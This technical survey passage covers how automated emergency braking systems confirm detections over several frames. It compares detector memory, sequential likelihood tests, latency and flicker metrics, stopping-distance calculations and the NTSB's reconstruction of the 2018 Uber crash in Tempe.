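The detector in *CAM3DNet* (2026) has a large memory, which holds 1,024 queries in four groups of 256. After each frame, it adds the 256 most confident queries and drops the oldest group. Few street scenes contain 256 objects, so many of these queries must be weak candidates. A half-hidden pedestrian can therefore stay in memory even if its score is far below any usual threshold, much as ByteTrack's lower threshold lets a weak detection continue a track.

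Memory also helps when an object is out of sight. *ForeSight* (2025) stores forecasts of where each object will be and can start a query from a forecast made several frames earlier, so it can look for a pedestrian where they should emerge from behind a van. *PQR3D* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has no lasting memory. It processes a short window of frames, passes confident queries from the older frames to the newest, and starts afresh for the next output. It scored 64.9 for average precision on nuScenes, another collection of driving recordings, which was a record at the time of publication. The window also limits how long an error can last, because frames outside it cannot affect the output.

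### How SAM 3 handles unconfirmed objects

A network with memory may still need a confirmation rule. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a Meta model that finds, outlines and follows every object in a video that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". Its detector examines each frame separately. Its tracker predicts where each outline will be in the next frame, using stored features from frames in which the object was clearly visible.

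The model delays its output by 15 frames, or half a second at 30 frames a second. During the delay, each new object gains a point for every frame in which a detection overlaps the tracker's prediction and loses a point for every frame without one. The model deletes the object if the total is below zero. With 16 frames in the window, this is an 8-of-16 rule. For the roadside post in the running example, about one new false detection in 280,000 would pass if frames were independent, but more than one in five would pass if each had an 80% chance of persisting into the next frame.

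After confirmation, the model keeps a running total over the object's whole life and hides the object when the total falls below zero. This rule has the same weakness as uncapped log-odds. An object detected in every frame for ten seconds has 300 points, so the rule would hide it only after another ten seconds of misses. Until then, the model depends on the tracker's estimate of whether the object is visible.

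Carion and colleagues compared the full model with a version without any of these rules, and with a conventional tracker that linked the same detector's output. The next table gives the results for one set of test videos, measured by a variant of the HOTA score and its two components.

| System | Overall | Finding objects | Keeping identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector, conventional tracker | 55.7 | 40.2 | 78.3 |
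| SAM 3 without the rules | 55.9 | 37.9 | 83.4 |
| SAM 3 | 58.0 | 40.9 | 83.4 |

The learned tracker was much better at keeping track of each object's identity but worse at reporting the right objects, so it had almost no overall advantage without the rules. Two other sets of videos showed a similar pattern. On BDD100K, a set of driving videos, the conventional tracker scored higher than the full model on a different metric, 51.0 to 47.2, although that test used only eight phrases.

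None of these scores reflects the half-second delay, because each output is compared with the frame it describes, however late it arrives. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in half a second.

### Networks that learn the likelihood ratio

A sequential test needs likelihood ratios that allow for correlation between frames, and engineers rarely know them. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*, trained neural networks to estimate them. In their method, SPRT-TANDEM, one network extracts features from each frame and a recurrent network combines the features of the latest frames. The output is the probability of each of two classes, given those frames.

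The method assumes that a frame depends only on the N frames before it. With N = 1 and both classes equally likely at the start, the log-likelihood ratio after t frames is:

Σ g(xₛ₋₁, xₛ) − Σ g(xₛ₋₁)

Here g is the logarithm of the odds the network gives for one class over the other after seeing the frames in brackets. The first sum runs from s = 2 to t and the second from s = 3 to t. Consecutive pairs of frames share one frame, and the second sum removes the double counting. In the persistent version of the running example, one hit has log-odds of 2.77 and two consecutive hits have 2.94, so a third consecutive hit adds only 2.94 − 2.77 = 0.17.

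In training, the method converts the estimated ratio at every frame into a number between 0 and 1 and penalises its distance from the true label. It also penalises errors in the class probabilities. Ebihara and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of video and compared it with a network that always used a fixed number of frames.

| Task | Fixed-length network | SPRT-TANDEM |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit, emerging from noise | 97.0% with 10 frames | 99.4% with 5 on average |
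| Handstand walking or handstand push-ups | 90.1% with 25 frames | 94.4% with 2 on average |
| Live or fake face | 99.0% with 15 frames | 99.8% with 1.2 on average |

Part of this gain comes from a better network, because the fixed-length classifier had a different design. When both methods used the same network on the digits, the test with a fixed number of frames still needed more frames. Modelling the correlation between frames helped less. With two frames on average, it raised accuracy on the handstand clips to 94.4%, from 92.9% when frames were treated as independent.

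These accuracies don't show whether the estimated ratios were correct. Ebihara and colleagues plotted speed against accuracy for many stopping limits, and a network whose ratios were all twice as large as they should be would have produced the same curve. But such errors would have broken the link between Wald's limits and the error rate, and a safety engineer needs that link. The handstand test also had only 105 clips, far too few to measure rare errors.

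*Toward Asymptotic Optimality* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier methods can estimate the ratios imprecisely. It presents two new methods that reduced the error on artificial data with known ratios. *The Power of Log-Sum-Exp* (2021) had already extended the approach to more than two classes.

Later work added deadlines. SPRT-TANDEM keeps its limits fixed and forces a decision when the video ends. *Learning the Optimal Stopping for Early Classification within Finite Horizons* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIRMBOUND, which calculates limits that usually move closer together as the deadline approaches. It works backwards from the last frame, where the system has to decide and the expected loss is the chance of an error times its penalty. One frame earlier, the system should continue only if the penalty for waiting plus the expected loss afterwards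 is lower than the expected loss from deciding now. Repeating this comparison back to the first frame gives a limit for each frame. The exact calculation is too slow for real video, so FIRMBOUND uses training data to estimate the expected loss from continuing. It often made fewer errors than fixed limits, and its decision times varied less.

*CC-AOS* (2026) trains one model for many deadlines and penalties for waiting, which would suit a car because its deadline changes with its speed. *Primal–Dual Alternating Neural Learning for Timely Classification with Performance Guarantees* (2026) lets the user set a required detection rate and a limit on cost, whereas FIRMBOUND minimises a weighted mix of errors and delay. *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (Ringel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses calibration data to set a stopping rule that guarantees a limit on the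 accuracy lost by deciding early. This limit is relative to the classifier's accuracy on the full video, so it gives no protection if that accuracy is poor.

### Why average precision hides flicker and delay

Developers usually choose between detectors by average precision. To calculate it, they lower the score threshold step by step and work out precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found) at each step. They then average the precision over all levels of recall. Every frame counts as a separate image, so shuffling the frames of a video would not change the result.

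Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, point out that a detector that finds an object very late, only in the second half of a video, can have the same average precision as one that flickers, finding it in every other frame. When they deleted the first five detections of every object from a detector's output, average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63.

Their alternative, average delay, counts the frames from an object's appearance to its first detection, up to a maximum of 30. It then combines the mean delays D at six false alarm levels:

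average delay = 1 / (mean of 1 / (D + 1)) − 1

This kind of average gives more weight to short delays, because the difference between no delay and one frame matters more than the difference between 14 and 15 frames. Deleting the first five detections raised the average delay from 9.0 to 13.8 frames.

A method that adds up features from earlier frames raised average precision from 0.642 to 0.675, but it also raised average detection delay from 9.0 to 10.2 frames. Adding more frames increased both further. In an example that Mao and colleagues plotted, the single-frame detector's score fluctuated widely and soon crossed the threshold, while the multi-frame score rose slowly. These detectors are old, and a network trained to react quickly might do better.

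The metric also permits many false alarms. Its strictest level allows one false box for every ten real ones. In a 30-frame-per-second video with one object in view, that is three false boxes a second, so a detector with a short average delay could still raise too many false alarms to be useful for emergency braking.

A confirmation rule can lower accuracy scores that are computed on separate frames. *WASABI* (2026) describes a program that stabilizes a car's map of the surrounding lanes and shows a new lane only after three consecutive matches. With tracking switched off, the program no longer held back new lanes, so its detection score rose from 0.412 to 0.422.

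### The stability index

Wang and colleagues designed a metric for flicker and shaking boxes. Their stability index compares two detections of the same object half a second apart:

SI = C × (P + S + H) / 3

C measures the stability of the confidence score. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the change in score to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the detector's scores. Dividing by this range prevents a detector from looking steadier just because its scores fall in a narrow range.

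P, S and H measure the stability of position, size and heading. The method first uses the true boxes to move both detections to a common position, which removes the object's real movement. To calculate P, it gives the two boxes the same size and heading and measures how much they overlap. It isolates size and heading in the same way, and sets H to zero if the heading error changes by 45 degrees or more. Suppose a score drops from 0.62 to 0.47 and the detector's score range is 0.9, which makes C 0.83. If P, S and H are 0.85, 0.91 and 0.93, the index is 0.75. If the detector fails to find the object in both frames, the index is 0.

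On the Waymo recordings, eleven detectors scored between 80.5 and 84.9 out of 100 for stability on vehicles and between 62.0 and 74.7 on pedestrians. Stability and accuracy on vehicles have a correlation of about 0.83 in Wang and colleagues' figures, although they report no evident correlation between the two. Accuracy is therefore a fair guide to stability, with exceptions. TransFusion, which adds camera images to lidar, was the most accurate detector for vehicles at 79.0 but had a stability of only 82.3. DSVT was almost as accurate, at 78.8, and had the highest stability, 84.9.

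The index misses or understates several problems. It covers only labelled objects, so a phantom car that flickers in and out does not affect it. It does not penalise a box that is always a metre too far to the left. A drop in score from 0.51 to 0.49 barely changes the index, even though it makes the object disappear at a threshold of 0.5. Because the two frames are half a second apart, a score that pulses exactly twice a second appears steady.

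To improve stability, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on pairs of nearby frames, each randomly flipped, rotated and scaled. Training penalised differences between the errors in the two frames as well as the errors themselves. This adds no computation when the detector is in use. For the detector CenterPoint, the stability index for vehicles rose from 80.5 to 86.0 and accuracy from 73.7 to 74.5. For pedestrians, the index rose from 68.4 to 73.1, but accuracy fell from 69.5 to 67.8. DSVT gained only 0.9 points for vehicles. Training CenterPoint on two altered copies of the same frame produced most of its gain for vehicles, raising the index to 85.4.

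This training may have a drawback that the index can't measure. The training rewards a detector for making the same error in neighbouring frames, but a confirmation rule works best when errors don't repeat.

Some flicker can be measured without labels. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) counts the pixels in drone video whose class changes between consecutive sampled frames. For the three methods tested, 15.7%, 25.4% and 29.5% of pixels changed class. Some of these changes come from the drone's movement, so the study used depth and camera position to match points on the ground between frames. For the steadiest method, this reduced the average rate of change over five scenes only from 30.3% to 26.2%, so most of the changes were real inconsistency. This type of metric can be used on any amount of unlabelled video, but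 a model that assigned every pixel the same class would get a perfect score.

### Learned memory or an explicit filter

A network with a learned memory can use evidence that a filter never receives, such as a leg visible below a parked van. But its false alarm rate has to be measured by testing, whereas an engineer can calculate the rate for a counting rule from the detector's errors and their persistence. To show with 95% confidence that a system brakes falsely less than once in 10,000 hours, a team needs about 30,000 hours of testing without a false activation. Strictly speaking, the team has to start again after retraining the network.

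Scores from a detector with memory are also harder to interpret. Calibration adjusts scores to match real probabilities, but the right adjustment may depend on how long the network has been following the object. A score of 0.9 can be more reliable in one frame than in another, such as the first and the twentieth. An engineer can check this by calibrating scores separately for each number of frames the object has been followed. Consecutive scores also draw on the same memory, so a tracker shouldn't treat them as independent.

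A separate monitor is only a partial safeguard. The monitor in *TRIM* raised false alarms on 24% of correct cases when set to catch half of a detector's errors, and on 64% when set to catch 90%. When set to catch 99%, every version tested, including those that used several frames, raised false alarms on more than 91% of correct cases.

A network with memory can also keep reporting an object after it has gone, because an old high-confidence query may score well enough to return to memory frame after frame. The network has no setting to limit how long this lasts unless the designer adds one. In a filter, the engineer sets this limit directly. Taherin and colleagues keep a confirmed object through at most two consecutive missed frames, and only if its last real detection scored at least 0.5. They advise defining the limit as a short period of time rather than a fixed number of frames, because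 the right number depends on how things move in the scene.

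## How long a system can afford to wait

A car must detect a pedestrian and confirm the detection early enough to brake to a stop before reaching them. The camera exposes an image and sends it to the computer, which searches it for objects. The system then waits for the additional frames its confirmation rule requires, the software decides whether to brake, and the brakes build up force. The next table gives plausible times for a car at 50 km/h.

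| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and readout | 0.03 s | 0.4 m |
| Computing | 0.12 s | 1.7 m |
| Confirmation by the 9-of-13 rule | 0.43 s | 6.0 m |
| Decision | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| Brake response | 0.30 s | 4.2 m |
| Total | 0.93 s | 13 m |

The computing and decision times are the upper bounds that *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) adopts from earlier literature. Computing time counts only once because, if the computer keeps up with the camera, it can process earlier frames while later ones arrive. The exposure and readout time is one frame at 30 frames a second.

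*Experimental Investigation and Performance Evaluation of Automated Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems* (2025) puts the response time of hydraulic disc brakes at 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. In its track tests, pre-filling the brake line cut this time by up to 36%. Pre-filling brings the pads into contact with the discs without slowing the car, so a system can do it while still waiting for evidence. The time the brakes then needed to reach steady deceleration differed by up to 0.22 seconds between road surfaces.

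Published running times often leave out part of the delay. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested large driving models on a real vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. One model, DriveVA, met the deadline when only its computation time was counted, but took a median of 1.50 seconds from the newest image to the finished plan. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) reports a processing time of 30.1 milliseconds for a roadside warning system, but treats the camera's delay as the main unknown and simulates delays of up to 500 milliseconds.

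*Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems* (Taylor, 2024) measured the response times of ten production cars from outside. The cars drove at 20 and 30 mph towards a pedestrian dummy that walked out from behind a fence. The median time from when half the dummy was visible to peak braking was 1.17 seconds over 195 activations, and the middle 80% took between 0.88 and 1.50 seconds. The BMW iX averaged about 0.87 seconds and the Volkswagen Golf between 1.45 and 1.90, depending on the scenario. The Golf also failed to brake in almost half its tests, though Taylor notes that poor calibration of that particular car could be the reason. The tests did not measure false activations, so we can't tell whether the slower cars had fewer of them.

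### Stopping distance and the cost of a late frame

A car at speed v that takes a time t to respond and then brakes with a constant deceleration a needs a stopping distance of:

s = v t + v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the second term is 12 metres. The response time of 0.93 seconds adds 13 metres, for a total of 25. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, rearrange the formula to give the time available for a response when an obstacle is a distance s away:

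available time = s / v − v / (2a)

They count detection delay against this time, along with computing and network delays. In the example, the stages other than confirmation take 0.50 seconds. If a pedestrian appears 30 metres ahead, confirmation can take up to 45 frames at 40 km/h, 23 at 50 km/h and 7 at 60 km/h. At 70 km/h, the car can't stop in time even if it acts on the first frame. A 9-of-13 rule therefore suits this car at 50 km/h but is too slow at 60 km/h.

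Each frame of waiting costs 0.46 metres at 50 km/h. If the car starts braking a time Δt after the last point at which it could have stopped, it runs out of road v Δt too early and hits the pedestrian at:

impact speed = √(2 a v Δt)

| Frames too late | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 km/h |
| 2 | 14 km/h |
| 4 | 20 km/h |
| 7 | 26 km/h |
| 13 | 35 km/h |
| 26 | 50 km/h |

The first late frame adds the most to the impact speed. Impact energy depends on the square of that speed and grows evenly, with each late frame adding about one twenty-sixth of the car's original kinetic energy.

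Latency can also delay hazard recognition by more than the latency itself. In a right turn simulated in *LAVQA* (2025), 100 milliseconds of latency delayed the recognition of high collision risk by 0.29 seconds, and 200 milliseconds delayed it by 0.75 seconds. At 300 milliseconds or more, the estimated risk did not cross the threshold before the collision.

### Acting now or never

Suppose the car has reached its last stopping point and must decide immediately. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_false the cost of a false activation and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. Braking does harm only if nothing is there, so its expected cost is (1 − p) C_false. The expected cost of not braking is p C_miss. Braking is better when:

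p C_miss > (1 − p) C_false

Solving for p gives the limit:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If hitting a pedestrian is 19 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake once the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1/20, or 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. In the running example, one detection raises the probability from 1% to 14%, so the car should brake on a single detection in either case.

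These limits seem very low compared with those of real emergency braking systems, whose makers accept many misses to avoid false activations. This is partly because those systems have a driver as backup. If an attentive driver would avoid nine in ten of these crashes anyway, a miss by the system does only a tenth as much harm on average, and the 5% limit rises to about 34%. A driverless car has no such backup, so it should brake on weaker evidence. Weighing the two harms is also partly a moral judgement, because a miss harms the pedestrian and a false activation harms the people in the car and behind it.

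### What one more frame is worth

A car that can still wait has a third option, which is to take one more frame and brake only if it contains a detection. With d and f as before, the probabilities of a detection with and without a pedestrian, the expected cost of waiting is:

(1 − p) f C_false + p (1 − d) C_miss + p d K

The first term covers a false detection in the new frame, and the second covers a real pedestrian that the detector misses in that frame. The third covers braking correctly but one frame later, where K is the extra harm from that delay.

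If C_false is 1 and C_miss is 19, then after one detection, with p at 14%, braking now has an expected loss of 0.86 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.57 + 0.11 K. Waiting is better when K is below 2.6. Before the last stopping point, K is zero because the car can still stop. At the last stopping point, if harm is proportional to impact energy, K is 19/26, or 0.73, and waiting one more frame is still slightly better. If even a light impact would seriously injure the pedestrian, K could be above 2.6, in which case the car should brake immediately.

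Waiting for another frame is useful only if that frame could change the decision. After two detections the probability is 72%, and failing to detect the object in the next frame would lower it only to 35%, still far above the 5% limit. If there is time for only one more frame, the car would brake whatever that frame showed, so it gains nothing by waiting. When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false activation, waiting for one last frame is already useless after the first detection.

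Persistent errors also reduce the value of waiting. With the 80% persistence from the earlier example, the expected loss from waiting is 0.82 + 0.13 K, so waiting is better only if K is below 0.30. With K at 0.73, the car should brake now. Correlated frames justify a longer confirmation period when there is plenty of time, but earlier action when each frame of delay does harm.

### Limits that fall as the deadline approaches

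The same comparison works when several frames remain if it is calculated backwards from the last chance to act, as in the FIRMBOUND method. Suppose waiting does no harm until the last stopping point, where the limit is 5%. The car should then brake early only if the probability would stay at or above 5% even after a miss in every remaining frame. For the example detector, this gives the following limits.

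| Frames left before the last chance | Probability needed to brake |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0 | 5% |

Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved a general version of this result for a choice between two hypotheses, with penalties for each observation, for errors and for missing the deadline. Wald's test has fixed limits, but they showed that with a deadline the best limits move towards each other over time and eventually meet. As the deadline gets closer, the expected penalty for waiting for one more observation never falls, while the expected penalty for an error at a given probability stays the same. The range of probabilities in which waiting is worthwhile can therefore only shrink.

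Their proof assumes that observations are independent, that the deadline becomes more likely to arrive soon the longer it has held off, and that missing it is at least as bad as guessing. In their simulations, the limits moved closer together earlier when the deadline was uncertain. A car's deadline is uncertain because the last point at which it can brake in time depends on grip. With a deceleration of 5 m/s² on a wet road, braking from 50 km/h takes 19 metres instead of 12, so the car must start braking about 16 frames earlier.

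A fixed confirmation delay doesn't adapt in this way. The flickering pedestrian from the earlier tables, detected in frames 1, 2, 4 and 6, satisfies a 3-of-5 rule at frame 4. If the last chance to stop is at frame 6, the falling limits also trigger braking at frame 4. If it is at frame 3, they trigger braking at frame 2, while the 3-of-5 rule is one frame late and leads to an impact at 10 km/h. If the pedestrian appears right at the last stopping point, the falling limits trigger braking at once, while the 3-of-5 rule leads to an impact at 17 km/h. When the deadline is far away, the 3-of-5 rule triggers braking too early, at a probability of 90%, even though there is time to wait for more frames. With a longer fixed delay, like the one second for which Uber's test car suppressed emergency braking, a car at 50 km/h travels farther during the delay than while braking.

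A falling limit allows more false activations at close range, where the car has to brake hardest. If a car brakes whenever the probability reaches 5%, up to 95% of the activations at that limit will be false. In Frazier and Yu's simulations, later decisions are also less accurate because the limits are lower.

A defender of falling limits can reply that the alternative at that moment is a 5% chance of hitting someone, which is worse under the chosen penalties. The low limit also matters mainly for objects that have just appeared. If the detector has reported nothing at a roadside post for five frames, the probability would reach 5% only after four detections in a row, assuming independent frames.

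This reply is convincing only if the probabilities are right. If the chance of a pedestrian after a single detection is 1% instead of 14%, the car will brake unnecessarily 99 out of 100 times when it acts on one. An engineer who doubts the probabilities could require at least two detections at any distance, but this delays braking by at least one frame when a pedestrian appears at the last moment.

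The limit should also stop falling once the car can no longer avoid the crash. Braking 13 frames too late removes only about half the impact energy. If harm is proportional to energy, the preventable harm falls from 19 to 9.5, and the limit for choosing between braking now and not braking at all rises from 5% to almost 10%.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Economists have studied a similar problem in decisions about land and natural resources. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody knew how valuable it would be if preserved. Development is permanent, but preserved land can be developed later. They showed that the chance to learn more adds to the value of preserving the land now, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

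The OECD calls this extra value quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that quasi-option value is not the same as the value of information in the whole decision, and can't exceed it.

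An airbag meets all three conditions while there is still time, since firing it is permanent and the next sensor reading may show that there is no crash. The argument for waiting is weaker than it is for land, however, because waiting can also cause irreversible harm, which a general preference for inaction would ignore. A wilderness left alone this year can be developed next year, but a car that passes the last point where it could stop in time can't go back, and nobody can undo the collision. Waiting keeps both options open until that point, but every frame of waiting after it gives up part of the benefit of braking, so the decision then depends on the comparison above.

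### Scoring a detector against the present

Streaming perception research compares a detector's output with the world at the moment the output is available, instead of with the frame the detector processed. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) introduced this approach in *Towards Streaming Perception*, using street videos recorded at 30 frames a second. For every frame, they scored the detector's latest finished output against the true boxes in that frame. The next table gives their results in average precision, out of 100.

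| Method | Time per image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, usual scoring | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Accurate detector, streaming | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector, streaming | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Intermediate detector, streaming | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Intermediate detector with scheduling and forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Slower version with scheduling and forecasting | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The accurate detector's boxes were out of date by the time they appeared, while the fast detector missed too many objects. Scheduling helped because it is sometimes better to leave the processor idle briefly and wait for a fresh frame than to start on one that will soon be old. Forecasting used a Kalman filter to move each box to the object's predicted current position. This compensated for some of the delay, so a slower, more accurate setting became the best choice.

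Delay still matters with newer detectors. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) trained a detector to predict the next frame directly, and later work has developed this idea. In *Bend the Clock*, Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026) used event cameras, which report changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole frames. On driving recordings, a delay of 33 milliseconds lowered a detector's score from 47.4 to 43.2. The loss was 0.5 points for the slowest-moving third of objects and 10.1 for the fastest third. A Kalman filter raised the overall score to 45.6, and a network trained to predict ahead raised it to 46.2. For systems that outline objects in video, *StreamDAM* (2026) reports that a simple streaming version lost nearly 19 points and that a redesigned one recovered about 97% of the loss.

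Prediction can correct the position of an object that the system has already found, but it can't recover the time lost before the first detection. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van while the computer is processing an older image, the system has no earlier detection of the pedestrian to predict from. Streaming scores are based on average precision, so they don't show how many times per hour a car would brake unnecessarily.

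### Fast and noisy or slow and accurate

The choice between a fast detector and a more accurate one can depend on the computer that runs them. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two detectors on two graphics processors in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*. On the stronger processor, BEVFormer scored 0.310 at 2.4 frames a second and BEVDet scored 0.289 at 12.6. On the weaker one, BEVFormer ran at only 0.3 frames a second and its score fell to 0.074, while BEVDet still scored 0.254 at 3.3. *Transtreaming* (2024) likewise found that a lighter network overtook a heavier one when delays were long.

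A larger model can still be the better choice if it finds objects earlier. In simulations by Sharma and colleagues, a large detector on a remote server found obstacles almost 20 metres earlier than a smaller one in the vehicle. The server was also faster, taking 29 milliseconds plus a typical network delay of 22, compared with 95 in the vehicle. But at 60 mph, the highest speed tested, a vehicle travels only about 1.2 metres in the 44 milliseconds saved, so most of the gain probably came from the better model.

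When a system adds up evidence over time, its delay depends on how much evidence it gains per second. The example detector gains an average log-likelihood ratio of 1.91 per frame, or 57 per second at 30 frames a second. Suppose a slower detector runs at 10 frames a second and reports a pedestrian in 95% of frames when one is present and in 1% when the object is a post. It gains 4.18 per frame, more than twice as much, but only 42 per second. At one false alarm in 10,000 hours, the approximate CUSUM formula gives a delay of 0.36 seconds for the fast detector and 0.47 for the slow one. If each detector also takes one frame interval to process an image, the totals are 0.40 and 0.57 seconds, a difference of more than two metres of travel at 50 km/h.

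That result reverses if errors persist. With 80% persistence, the fast detector's gain falls to 4.8 per second, because most of its extra frames repeat the same errors. If the slow detector's errors last equally long in seconds, it gains 6.5 per second, and its delay is about 3.0 seconds, compared with 4.4 for the fast detector. A faster, noisier detector is better only if its extra frames add enough new evidence.

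The best balance between speed and accuracy can also change during a journey. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) shows that this balance depends on the scene and adjusts it while the system runs.

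## Emergency braking on the road: waiting too long and braking for nothing

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system, which used a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The system waited one second before any emergency braking, to avoid braking for nothing, and that delay was one of several causes of the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

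### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane, and the pedestrian was crossing from its left. The next table follows the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
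| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | stationary, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the system tracked her until the crash. But the system kept changing her classification, and each time it treated her as a new object with no earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways.

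When an object had no history, the system predicted its path based on its class. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. None of these predictions had the pedestrian crossing the road. The system could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

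At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path, the plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

In an emergency, Uber's system suppressed braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB it was concerned that false alarms could send the car into extreme manoeuvres for no reason. During that second, the system could check the hazard and look for another path, and the human operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the second began.

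An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the suppression ended. Even then, the system planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if the permitted braking could prevent the collision. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until 1 second before impact. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of measures against the complacency that comes from watching a machine that rarely fails. The pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's limited oversight of testing also contributed.

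### What earlier braking could have done

The NTSB's speeds and times allow a rough estimate of how much each technical limit mattered. When the system registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. The next table gives the car's estimated speed at the point of impact for different ways of braking.

| Braking | mph | km/h |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 39 | 63 |
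| One-second wait, then 7 m/s² | 37 | 60 |
| No wait, deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³ | 35 | 56 |
| No wait, deceleration builds up at 20 m/s³ | 23 | 37 |
| No wait, 7 m/s² immediately | 18 | 28 |
| No wait, 9 m/s² immediately | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, the car would have stopped about 1.5 metres short of the pedestrian. Tempe police calculated that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so the 1.5 metres and the 18 mph above are best cases. The 35 mph is slightly too high because the car was already slowing gently for a turn. Starting from that deceleration, the impact speed would have been about 31 mph.

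Removing only the one-second wait would have achieved very little. Stopping from 43.2 mph at 7 m/s² takes 27 metres, and the car had 22, so the system would still have judged the crash unavoidable and ruled out hard braking. Keeping the wait but allowing hard braking to soften a crash would have reduced the impact speed by about 2 mph. With both changes, the limit on how fast braking could build up would still have kept the impact speed above 30 mph.

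Removing all three limits could have cut the impact speed to 18 mph and the impact energy by about 80%. The car would also have arrived 0.4 seconds later, time for a person to walk roughly half a metre. That might have been enough for the pedestrian to get clear, depending on which part of the car would have hit her.

Losing the pedestrian's tracking history was more damaging than any of these limits. Even though its braking built up slowly, the system could have stopped the car if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, one second before it registered the emergency and three seconds after the lidar first detected her. Braking then would have stayed within Uber's limits, so the one-second wait would not have applied. If the tracker had kept her positions for those three seconds, it could have estimated her velocity from about four metres of sideways movement, however it classified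 her.

An attentive operator could also have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. An alert at the start of the suppression would probably have helped little in this case, because it would have come only about 0.2 seconds before the operator looked up.

The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off. Its radar operated on the same frequencies as Uber's, and its brake controller could not choose between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

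Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, reproduced the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. A production system would therefore probably have started braking before Uber's system detected an emergency.

### Uber's reasons and its later changes

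Uber had some reason to fear unnecessary braking. Its records from September 2016 to March 2018 list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. These figures don't show how many followed unnecessary braking, since drivers also run into cars that stop for good reason.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre can be reasonable in an error-prone system still under development. It objected to combining that suppression with a ban on automatic braking to soften a crash, which left the operator as the only protection. Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months before the crash.

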